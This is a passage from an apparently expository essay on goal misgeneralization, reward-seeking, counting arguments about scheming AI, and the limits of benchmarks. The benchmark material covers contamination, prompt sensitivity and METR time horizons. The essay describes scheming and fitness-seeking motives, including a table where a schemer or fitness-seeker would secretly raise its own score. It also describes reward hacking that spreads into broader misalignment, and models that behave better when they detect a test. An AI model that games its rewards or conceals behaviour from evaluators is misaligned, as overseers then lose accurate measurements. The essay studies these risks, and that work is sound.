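Their other language example is less clearly a case of goal misgeneralization. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. If its training had contained few harmful questions, the goal "be informative" would have worked as well during training as "be informative unless it does harm". But OpenAI had told the people who rated answers to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the shoplifting advice. In that case the feedback was wrong, and the example would be specification gaming rather than goal misgeneralization.

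This ambiguity recurs in later language models, because their developers rarely have a reward as clear as reaching a coin. The goblins in the output of OpenAI's models came from a reward that was meant to encourage a playful style but tended to favour mentions of particular creatures. A developer who sees only the resulting behaviour may struggle to tell whether the reward was faulty or the model generalized badly from a correct one.

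### Why training objectives need not become aims

A spam filter is trained on one loss, and its builder can reasonably describe it as trying to minimize errors. A deployed language model has been trained to predict text, to imitate chosen responses and, through reinforcement learning, to earn several rewards. These objectives conflict. For example, text prediction favours a mistake that people usually make, while a reward for correct answers penalizes it. So at most one of these objectives could be the goal of the finished model, and there are good reasons to doubt that any of them is.

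Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that reward shapes a policy without in general becoming its aim. A policy is the rule by which a model chooses actions. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the change to the weights θ after an action a in situation s is

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s),$$

where π is the probability of the action and R the reward that followed. The gradient gives the direction that makes the action more likely, and R sets how far to go. The policy doesn't need to receive R as an input or contain any representation of it.

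Suppose a model in training writes a program that passes its tests and earns a reward of 1. The update strengthens whatever made the model write that program, which could be careful reading of the instructions, a preference for tidy code or a habit of looking up the expected outputs. The update would also strengthen thoughts about reward if they had helped produce the program, but it does not favor them over other causes.

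CoinRun and the agent that followed its partner both give some support to this argument. That agent received its past rewards as an input and could in principle have detected that following was losing it points, but it still followed. In the CoinRun network, training produced a part that chooses moves and a "critic" that estimates future reward, and the two were inconsistent. Although the reward was for reaching the coin, the critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the network kept moving to the right and passed through it in all 114 cases where it got that far.

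One serious reply to Turner's claim concerns the choice of algorithm. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online discussion of the claim, reports the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning methods. The case is clearest for systems that plan. A program that searches through possible moves and picks the one with the highest predicted reward maximizes predicted reward by construction. Turner's argument was about methods without such a search.

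Another reply is that pretraining can give a model thoughts about reward for reinforcement learning to strengthen. A network that starts from random weights has no such thoughts, but a language model has read about reinforcement learning before its own begins, so in the first week of that training it could already reason about what a grader will accept. Turner has since accepted that this makes reward-seeking more likely than the original argument implied.

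Training on a variety of tasks may also favour reward-seeking. A comment on *Physics of RL*, an essay on how reward-seeking could emerge, points out that reinforcement learning in many environments can favour thinking that is useful in all of them. Writing tidy code helps only with programming, but working out how the grader awards points helps with programming, mathematics and customer service. Every environment could therefore strengthen it, provided that what the model learns in one carries over to the others. In CoinRun, by contrast, more variety brought the network's goal closer to the intended one. Variety removes only the shortcuts that fail in some environments, and working out how points are awarded could succeed in all of them.

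*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* observes that the rival predictions share a justification. Each describes motives that would lead to high reward in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* sorts such motives into three families. A coding model that could secretly edit its own score shows how they might come apart:

| Motive | Why it does well in training | What the model might do with the score |
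|---|---|---|
| **Kludge:** a mixture of aims such as tidy code and satisfied users | Together these aims lead to good programs | Leave it alone |
| **Fitness-seeker:** aims at the score, or at being the kind of model that training keeps | Good programs raise the score | Raise it |
| **Schemer:** aims at something that it could achieve with influence after training | A good score preserves that influence | Whatever best preserves its influence |

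*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* concludes that almost identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment. Turner is right to warn against assuming that reward becomes the goal, but whether a particular language model will pursue reward is an empirical question that the argument doesn't settle.

### When models learn to exploit rewards

Reward hacking doesn't establish that a model seeks reward, because a model that writes the expected outputs into its program could be pursuing the score, trying to pass the tests or repeating a habit that worked. Even if it writes that it plans to "get a high reward", it could just mean "do well". Better evidence would come from a situation where the model can either finish the task or get the reward, but not both.

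Reward hacking can lead a model to misbehave beyond the tasks where it learned to hack. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported this in a model that had learned to exploit the rewards in real coding environments. They first told the model about possible exploits, either in its prompt or through further training on documents that described them, and it then learned to use them during reinforcement learning. The result resembles emergent misalignment, but it didn't require a dataset of bad answers.

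*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) discusses this result alongside two others. Misalignment also followed training on small, artificial examples of reward hacking, and it followed reinforcement learning with rewards that had no harmful content. The common factor could be what the behaviour implies about the character who does it. Someone who rigs a test is probably dishonest in other ways, but someone who rigs it on request may not be. Inoculation prompting is based on the same idea.

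In CoinRun, the network learned a different goal even though the coin reward was correct. In reward hacking on coding tasks, the reward itself is faulty, and the model learns to obtain it and also learns other behaviors that were never rewarded.

### Training a model against its own beliefs

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that training on wrong answers to trivia questions can cause broad misalignment, as bad medical advice and rigged tests can. The amount depends on how strongly the answers contradict the model's own knowledge. Most developers would try to keep bad medical advice and rigged tests out of their data, but they may worry less about wrong trivia answers.

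The researchers had models write wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, then rewrite each answer three times to make it worse. Another model rated how wrong each answer was, and the researchers divided the answers into five levels. For a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, one answer at the mildest level was Madrid, and one at the most extreme level was that the tower is floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

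Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, separately on each level of error. On unrelated questions, the version trained on the mildest mathematical errors gave misaligned answers 4% of the time, and the version trained on the worst did so over 60% of the time. The fine-tuned models mostly kept their general ability. The correlation between misalignment and the original model's disbelief in the training answers was above 0.8 in all four subjects.

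The two measures of "belief" here were the probability the model gave to the true answer in a multiple-choice question and a linear probe that estimates from the model's activations whether a statement is true. After training, the models wrote wrong answers to new questions in the same subject, but in multiple-choice questions they still gave the true answers more probability.

The first experiment can't separate the effects of disbelief and absurdity. Anyone who says the Eiffel Tower floats in the Gulf of Mexico is joking or being hostile, so the more extreme answers are also stronger evidence of an uncooperative character. The second experiment is more informative because it kept the false claim the same.

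Villegas-Suarez and colleagues chose 12 recent facts that the model had clearly learned. They created two sets of training examples for a false version of each. For one set, they instructed a model to assert the false version and never admit that it was false. For the other, they described a world in which the false version was true, along with its consequences. They removed these instructions before fine-tuning, so the training data contained only questions and answers.

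Both training sets taught the model to state the false fact. But the set based on a coherent world caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, and after training on it, the model's internal representation usually favoured the false version. Among models trained on the other set, those whose probe still favoured the truth more strongly were more misaligned (a correlation of 0.96, excluding one exception, a fact about Pluto).

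The researchers suggest that the conflict between what a model outputs and what it represents as true causes the misalignment. The evidence fits this, but the two sets also differed enough in wording for a simple word-counting classifier to distinguish them. The single-fact results come from 12 facts and one model. A developer who updates a model's knowledge should still take them seriously, because ordinary screening would have missed the problem. A safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of the false-fact examples in any set, compared with at least 76% of openly harmful medical and financial advice. Persona vectors detected the falsehoods but didn't predict which set would do more damage.

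These experiments trained a model to state something new about the world. No part of the loss rewarded hostility, just as no part of the CoinRun reward favored running past coins.

### Behaviour learned from descriptions

A language model can learn a behavior from text that merely says it behaves that way. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but on no examples of Pangolin doing so. The model still learned to respond in German as Pangolin.

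The log loss on those paraphrases covers only English words about Pangolin. A model that memorized them and kept answering in English would have had the same loss, so the German replies came from how the model connects the facts it has learned to its behavior. This is surprising given the reversal curse, but the paraphrases may have helped, as rephrased facts did in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments.

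A description can also make a model's behaviour depend on the situation. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained the model Llama Nemotron on documents about itself. The documents described it as adding type hints (notes that specify what kind of data a piece of code expects) only when someone is evaluating it. After this training, the model added type hints when it was told that it was being evaluated or could infer this. Type hints are harmless, but the experiment shows that a model can learn from descriptions of itself to behave differently when it is being evaluated.

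So developers have to consider what their training text says about AI systems as well as which responses they reward. The text's influence may become visible only after post-training, as in the experiment on synthetic persona pretraining.

### Can we count the possible goals?

If several goals fit the training data, it is tempting to ask how many there are and infer which kind a model will probably have. Joe Carlsmith examined this reasoning in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on models that might behave well in training as part of a strategy to gain power later. The strict version of the argument runs as follows:

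1. A model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since good behaviour in training helps it to pursue that goal later.
3. So there are more schemers than non-schemers among the models that earn high reward.
4. Other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith preferred a "hazy" version, arguing only that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that was somewhat above human level, aware of its situation, and trained with the standard methods of the time.

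Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalize. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit the training data perfectly is

$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000-992}.$$

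On any new problem, only one answer in 19,999 is right. A function drawn at random from this set would get about 0.005% of new problems right, but real networks learn to add. Networks can represent the bad functions too, so their success needs another explanation. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment that deliberately found networks with near-perfect training accuracy and test accuracy close to chance. These networks were near neighbours of one found by ordinary training, which scored 98.5% on the test set.

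They think the mistake is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, illustrates the problem with a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. The puzzle is to find the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The answer is 1/3 if you pick the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you pick its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if you pick its midpoint at random from anywhere in the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to draw the chord. Likewise, the share of goals that are dangerous depends on how one lists the goals, and training does not work by drawing from any such list.

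Defenders of counting answer that one should count settings of the network rather than functions. In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes argues that this gives the right prediction about addition. Suppose a network's memory is a string of n bits, and that a rule for adding takes 1,000 of them. A table of the 992 training answers takes about 14,000, at 14.3 bits each. The remaining bits can be anything, so

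$$\frac{\text{settings that add}}{\text{settings that use the table}} \approx \frac{2^{\,n-1{,}000}}{2^{\,n-14{,}000}} = 2^{13{,}000}.$$

Simple rules get the higher count because they leave more of the memory free. (I chose 1,000 bits for illustration, but any rule much shorter than the table gives the same result.) Counting this way is the same as preferring simple solutions, and it predicts that networks generalize.

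Byrnes then applies it to goals. A capable schemer would give the right answers in training whatever its goal was, so the part of the memory that specifies the goal could hold almost anything, and most possible contents aren't "be helpful". This revives the argument but requires a large assumption, that the model can already plan, understand that it is in training and deceive. The CoinRun network could do none of this. Byrnes accepts that counting gives negligible evidence of danger if such scheming is ruled out for other reasons, and that deception takes extra computation, because a deceiver has to keep track of both the truth and its story.

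The same comments include a dispute about CoinRun. One commenter noted that a network trained with a few randomly placed coins learned to go for the coin, even though astronomically many bizarre rules would have fitted the training levels and failed elsewhere. Another replied that, under any reasonable account of what networks favour, most of the likely ways to generalize would still not be what we want. The first commenter asked why that doesn't rule out image classifiers and helpful assistants, which do mostly work. I think this is a good question, and answering it requires explaining what training favours rather than counting the possible rules again.

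Belrose and Pope also reject the idea that a goal is a separate component that training could fill with anything. In their view, to describe a model's goals is to describe patterns in its behaviour. This weakens the case for schemers, since a schemer needs an aim that differs from everything it does in training. Goal misgeneralization is still possible, because Shah and colleagues also define goals by behaviour, and their definition still applies to the network that ran past the coin.

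Their conclusion that the chance of spontaneous scheming is perhaps 0.1% or less goes too far. Refuting an argument for scheming doesn't provide evidence against it. They do offer some evidence against scheming, such as networks' tendency to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, but it is indirect.

### What success on familiar data establishes

The addition example also differs from the question about goals because its test problems, though drawn from the same distribution as the training problems, could distinguish the rule for adding from a table of memorized answers. The two give different answers on those problems. A similar test can't distinguish a network that goes for the coin from one that goes right, because both act the same way on every ordinary CoinRun level, including levels that neither was trained on.

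Bayes' rule makes this precise. Let A be the intended goal and B another that leads to the same behaviour on familiar data. After n successes on an i.i.d. test set, the odds are

$$\frac{P(A\mid \text{successes})}{P(B\mid \text{successes})}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\left(\frac{1}{1}\right)^{n}.$$

They are the same as before the test, however large n is. But if a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, its failure rate on situations of that kind is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. This rules out every goal that would often cause failures in those situations. That may be most of what a developer needs if the product's users send the same kinds of requests as its testers.

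Situations where the goals lead to different behavior are far more informative. Suppose a coin-seeking network always gets a randomly placed coin, while one that just runs right gets it 55% of the time. Each coin collected then multiplies the odds that the network is seeking coins by 1/0.55, or about 1.8, and 20 in a row multiply them by more than 150,000. Missing a coin that the network could easily have reached would be strong evidence against coin-seeking.

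But someone has to think of moving the coin to design such a test. Shah and colleagues point out that countless features of the world stay fixed throughout training, and a developer can't vary them all. They imagine a scheduling assistant that learned before the pandemic to book restaurants and kept pushing for them when its user asked for a video call. The calculation also assumes that the network behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. That is safe for CoinRun but not for a model that can tell when someone is evaluating it, as Hua and colleagues' Llama Nemotron can.

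## What benchmark scores can and cannot show

The office that supplied the Spambase emails can trust its filter's 7% error rate for four reasons. New mail there resembles the test mail. The engineer kept the test emails out of the training set. Every email reaches the filter in the same form, as 57 numbers. And the filter treats a test email like any other, because nothing in those numbers shows whether an email is part of a test.

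Developers report language models' scores on many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. None of the four reasons necessarily holds for these models.

### Users choose the questions

GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). The Remote Labor Index tests models on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The same model scored about 21% on it, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

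The two scores are compatible because they are averages over collections of tasks that barely overlap. A FrontierMath problem includes everything the solver needs and has one answer that a program can check. A freelance project comes with a client's brief, and the result can fail in many ways. If a model had an independent 86% chance of meeting each of a project's ten requirements, it would have only a 22% chance of meeting all ten.

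Scores on two benchmarks may still rise together across models, as the rates of a trained behaviour on two subjects did in the probit-line experiments. But researchers have to test many models on both benchmarks before they can use such a trend to make predictions.

Most users want to know about a third collection of tasks, their own. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, wrote down how this changes the quantity that matters. Let t(x, f(x)) be 1 if model f answers question x correctly and 0 if it doesn't. A classical test estimates

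$$\sum_x p(x)\,t(x,f(x)),$$

where p is a fixed distribution of questions. The success rate that users experience is

$$\sum_x h(x\mid f)\,t(x,f(x)),$$

where h is the distribution of questions that people choose to give to this particular model.

People decide what to use a model for based on what they have seen it do, so a more capable model can be wrong more often in use. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. People who try the first model may correctly decide to use it only for arithmetic, and its answers will always be right. People who try the second may conclude that it is good at all mathematics. If they then ask it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of its answers will be wrong.

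To find out how people extrapolate, the researchers asked survey respondents how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed the respondents how a model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. The survey produced 18,972 examples, with questions from 79 benchmark tasks.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, respondents didn't change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and used more of those. Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. BERT predicted a 46% chance that someone would revise an estimate after seeing a wrong answer, compared with 32% after a right one.

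People were much better at this kind of extrapolation when the answers came from another person than from a language model, according to MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024). A person who can work out a difficult economic quantity can nearly always do simple arithmetic, but Llama-2 70B got a question about such a quantity right and a simple arithmetic question wrong. It also correctly tracked which positions three football players had swapped into, then failed on an almost identical question.

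Vafa and colleagues used BERT's estimates of people's beliefs to score eight models from that period. A model scored well if its right and wrong answers came where people expected them. They varied the weight on wrong answers to represent users who would rely on a model only if they were at least 50%, 90%, 95% or 99% confident in it. GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight at the 50% threshold (0.569) and the lowest at the 99% threshold (0.379).

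The researchers concluded that more capable models can do worse when mistakes have serious consequences, because they inspire false confidence. The evidence for this is thin. GPT-4 ranked last, but at the 99% threshold all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392, and the researchers estimated these scores from 500 sampled pairs of questions. At that threshold, the score almost entirely measures how much people doubted wrong answers. The scores therefore imply that people gave every model's wrong answers, on average, a little over a 60% chance of being right. This is more worrying than GPT-4's last place, and it doesn't depend on small differences between models. People may have become better at judging language models since 2024.

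### Test questions in the training data

A test set overstates a model's ability if the model has already trained on the questions. This is called contamination, and it is hard to avoid when the training data is a large part of the web and people post benchmark questions there. Suppose a model has memorized the answers to 20% of a test and can solve 60% of the remaining questions. Its score will be

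$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.68,$$

which would put it ahead of an uncontaminated model that can really solve 65%.

Contamination is possible for classifiers too. Zhang and colleagues' Inception network memorized 50,000 random labels, so it could also have memorized a leaked test set. But an engineer who has the whole training set can search it for test items and delete them. Outside evaluators of a language model usually can't see its training data. Developers can, but a search for matching strings misses translations, paraphrases and forum threads that discuss the solution.

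Another way to detect contamination is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty and see whether the score falls. Evaluators can also withhold information that a model would need to solve the problem without recalling the answer. Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam did this in *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) with SWE-bench, a popular coding benchmark built from real bug reports in public software projects. They gave models only the text of a report, without the project's code, and asked which file contained the bug. Accuracy reached 76% on SWE-bench, but no more than 53% on reports from projects outside the benchmark.

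The difference suggests that models remembered something about the benchmark's projects. It doesn't show how much this inflated their SWE-bench scores, since naming the right file is only part of fixing a bug. Judging by the 53%, bug reports also often contain clues to the file, and some projects may have more predictable file names than others.

Keeping questions private helps keep them out of training data. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, says that some of METR's tasks are private and that METR runs open models on them only through providers that store no data. But even an unpublished question can be easier for a model because it resembles common text.

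### When the right answer is unlikely text

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that language models would do better when the correct answer was a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability should be irrelevant. They conjectured that next-word prediction shapes a model more than instruction tuning does, because it takes up much more of the training.

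One of their tests used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an improbable one. When asked to reverse a list of words, it was right 97% of the time if the result was a probable sentence and 53% if it wasn't.

The frequency of the task also affected accuracy. A shift of 13 letters is over 100 times more common on the internet than a shift of 12, though the two are equally hard to decode. In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." With a shift of 12, it decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." GPT-4 also correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.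 When asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31 instead, it gave 457.6, but the correct answer is 490.2.

Bayes' rule offers a way to understand these errors. If x is the coded message and y a possible answer, then

$$p(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p(y)\;p(x\mid y).$$

Only one sentence fits a coded message, so a perfect decoder would ignore how common each sentence is in text, p(y). But suppose a model's decoding is unreliable and favours the correct sentence over a more natural one by only 100 to 1. If the natural sentence is 1,000 times more common in text, the model will give the wrong answer 10 times the probability of the correct one. The same decoding is good enough when the correct sentence is also the natural one.

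By this reasoning, better decoding should weaken the effect but may not remove it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues found this pattern in a preview version of o1, the first OpenAI model to reason at length before answering. The model's accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

In each of five pairs of tasks, one common and one rare, o1 did about equally well on both, whereas earlier models had done much worse on the rare ones. The tests may have been too easy to show a difference. On a harder version of a sorting task, which used only words that began with "i", o1 was better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order.

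A model can score almost the same on two tasks even when one takes it much more reasoning. When forming acronyms, o1 scored 100% using the first letter of each word and 99.9% using the second letter, but it used far more tokens with the second letter. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have called the two tasks equally difficult.

These numbers come from models that are two to three years old, and a current model that can run a short program could decode any shift cipher exactly. The method is still useful because a benchmark that includes only the standard form of a task can't distinguish a general skill from a familiar routine. Evaluators should therefore also test rare forms that are no harder.

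### The way of asking

A spam filter has one input format, but an evaluator testing a language model has to choose the wording of the question, the layout, the number of solved examples to include, the tools the model may use, how long it may reason and how to recognize a correct answer.

The formatting of a prompt can greatly affect a model's score. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed details such as spacing, capital letters and the punctuation between parts of a prompt. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B on a single task varied by up to 76 percentage points.

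*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that much of this variation comes from scoring methods that fail to recognize correct answers. It tested seven newer models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates. Many evaluations look for an exact string, such as "(B)", or compare the probabilities of the answer options, so a model that writes the correct answer in another form gets no credit. When another language model judged whether the answers were right, the scores varied much less and the ranking of the models was more stable.

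Either way, a low score may only mean that the evaluator asked badly. If S(π) is a model's true success rate with prompt π, and we take its ability to be the best rate that any prompt can bring out, then

$$\text{ability} = \max_{\pi} S(\pi) \;\ge\; S(\pi_0)$$

for whichever prompt π₀ the evaluator happened to use. The score is a lower bound on ability.

Janus objected to testing base models as if they were supervised ones, and another pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, shared the objection. Part of the complaint was that a good base model will write a mediocre answer if the most plausible continuation of the prompt is a mediocre student's answer. Nostalgebraist compared the GPT-3 paper's tests to measuring the IQ of a superintelligent alien while it was drunk and playing eight games of chess.

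The inequality still holds for assistants, even though they usually try to answer correctly. GPT-6 Astra scored 21% on the Remote Labor Index with a particular set of tools and instructions, and a better set might raise the score. Shah and colleagues' definition of capability allows for this because it includes whatever a little prompting or fine-tuning would bring out.

A score is a lower bound on a model's ability only if the successes are genuine. Contamination or a scoring flaw that the model exploits can push the score above that ability. METR therefore searches its runs for reward hacking, and several people check the suspicious ones before it publishes a result.

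Trying many prompts and reporting the best score can also overstate a model's ability. Suppose a model gets half of all questions right whatever the prompt. On a test of 100 questions, its score will have a standard deviation of five points due to chance. If the evaluator tries 12 prompts and the chance errors are independent, the best score will be about 58% on average. METR avoids this problem by choosing the tools and setup on a small group of tasks, then measuring performance on a larger, separate group.

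Even a perfect estimate of the most a model can do wouldn't show what an ordinary user will get from it. That maximum matters to someone assessing whether the model could help with a cyberattack, because attackers will look for the best prompt. A company choosing software for its staff needs to know the average result with the prompts its staff will write.

### Models that recognize tests

A language model processes a test as it does any other prompt, so it can detect that the prompt looks like a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) asked models to judge whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from a test or from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5,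 and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

Models also recognize tests without being prompted to. In about 13% of transcripts from Anthropic's 2025 automated tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model remarked that it might be in a test. The true rate of recognition could be much higher, since this figure counts only transcripts where the model mentioned this possibility. Newer models have since surpassed all of these, and there is little reason to expect them to be worse at recognizing tests.

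A model's ability to recognize tests distorts its benchmark scores only if it behaves differently when it detects one. Suppose a model leaks private data in 1% of the conversations it classifies as real and never in those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 90% of tests and 90% of real conversations correctly, evaluators will measure a leak rate of 0.1%, while the rate in real conversations will be 0.9%. A larger test set would only make the 0.1% estimate more precise. The i.i.d. assumption fails here because the model's behavior depends on features that differ between tests and real use, even if those features are irrelevant to the task.

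Such a model could have learned this behavior from text, without pursuing a hidden plan. Many texts describe people and AI systems behaving better when observed, and Hua and colleagues' Llama Nemotron model learned from descriptions alone to add type hints mainly when someone was evaluating it.

Hua and colleagues built that model to find out whether evaluators could counteract the problem. They first trained it on the documents, from which it also learned that a certain cue always indicates a test. They then reinforced its use of type hints in evaluations through further training. When they steered the finished model's activations in a direction associated with not being evaluated, it behaved as it would in deployment, even with the cue present.

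They had computed the steering direction from the original model, before either stage of training. A developer could therefore prepare such a direction before a model learns to behave differently in tests. But the researchers knew what behaviour to look for because they had trained the model to show it. With an ordinary model, an evaluator who saw no change after steering wouldn't know whether the model already behaved the same way outside tests or the steering had failed.

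### Measuring the length of tasks

A benchmark also stops measuring progress once the best models score close to 100%, as they do on FrontierMath's Tier 4. Percentages on different tests can't be compared.

METR addresses both problems by describing ability in units of human working time. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes human experts, that the model completes half the time. The steps are as follows:

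1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. The average is a geometric mean, which limits the influence of very slow attempts.
2. The model attempts each task several times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t.$$

The horizon is the value of t at which p is one half, or 2^(α/β). Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and β is 0.6. Eight hours is two doublings longer, so the log-odds there are −1.2 and the model succeeds 23% of the time. Its 80% horizon, the value of t at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is about 24 minutes.

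METR's time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, and a model usually spends much less time working on them. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average over tasks, so the odds on a particular task can be far from even. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at around a third and had mixed results on the rest. The model would be useless to someone whose work consists of tasks like the ones it always failed.

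Kwa and colleagues put o3's horizon at about 110 minutes. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

Several reanalyses have supported the trend more than the individual horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference in speed between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, equivalent to a little over four months of progress at the current pace.

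In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) studied 26 models on METR's earlier set of 228 tasks. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human timing and used an expert's value instead. They also replaced the straight line in the formula with a flexible curve and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were about equally difficult for the models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

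Long tasks are the hardest to measure, because they are expensive to create and few people will spend days on one. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks, which is why it needed a new set.

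### From clean tasks to real work

METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Most have self-contained instructions and a result that a program can check. The human times come from skilled people who are new to the problem, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

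METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, including self-driving and computer use, with less reliable data. Horizons grew exponentially there too, but their lengths differed greatly. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

Models also do poorly on tasks that call for judgement. For its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning and benchmarks both work best when a program can check the answer, so progress may be systematically faster on benchmarks than on work that can't be checked automatically.

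Records from inside AI companies also suggest that benchmarks overstate how long a task models can complete in practice. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. That rate implies a horizon far shorter than 27 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success and finds that estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

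The size of this gap is uncertain because Naam converted the scores of the companies' models on a general index of capabilities into horizons, rather than using METR's own measurements. The internal figures are also averages over tasks that employees chose, a case of Vafa and colleagues' h(x | f). As models improve, employees will probably hand over harder or vaguer tasks, so the success rate could stay level while the models become much more useful. A fixed benchmark avoids this problem but measures success on tasks that somebody else chose, so it is best to use both kinds of evidence.

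### Testing across many contexts

Evaluators who care about a model's conduct rather than its skill often need to know whether a behaviour ever appears. They can test for the same behaviour while varying everything else, including the subject, the format, the system prompt and any signs that the conversation is a test. The experiments on conditional misalignment did this and found misbehaviour that the usual questions had missed. It also helps to report results separately for each context and each behaviour, because models with the same overall rate of emergent misalignment often misbehaved in different ways.

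Five features of a prompt with six options each already produce 7,776 combinations, and running each one 20 times takes more than 155,000 conversations. Evaluators can test a random sample of combinations instead. A sample of 500 would very probably reveal a fault that appears in 5% of the combinations, but it would have only about a 6% chance of including any particular combination. A fault that depends on a feature nobody thought to vary, such as whether the user is on a fishing trip, may not appear at all.
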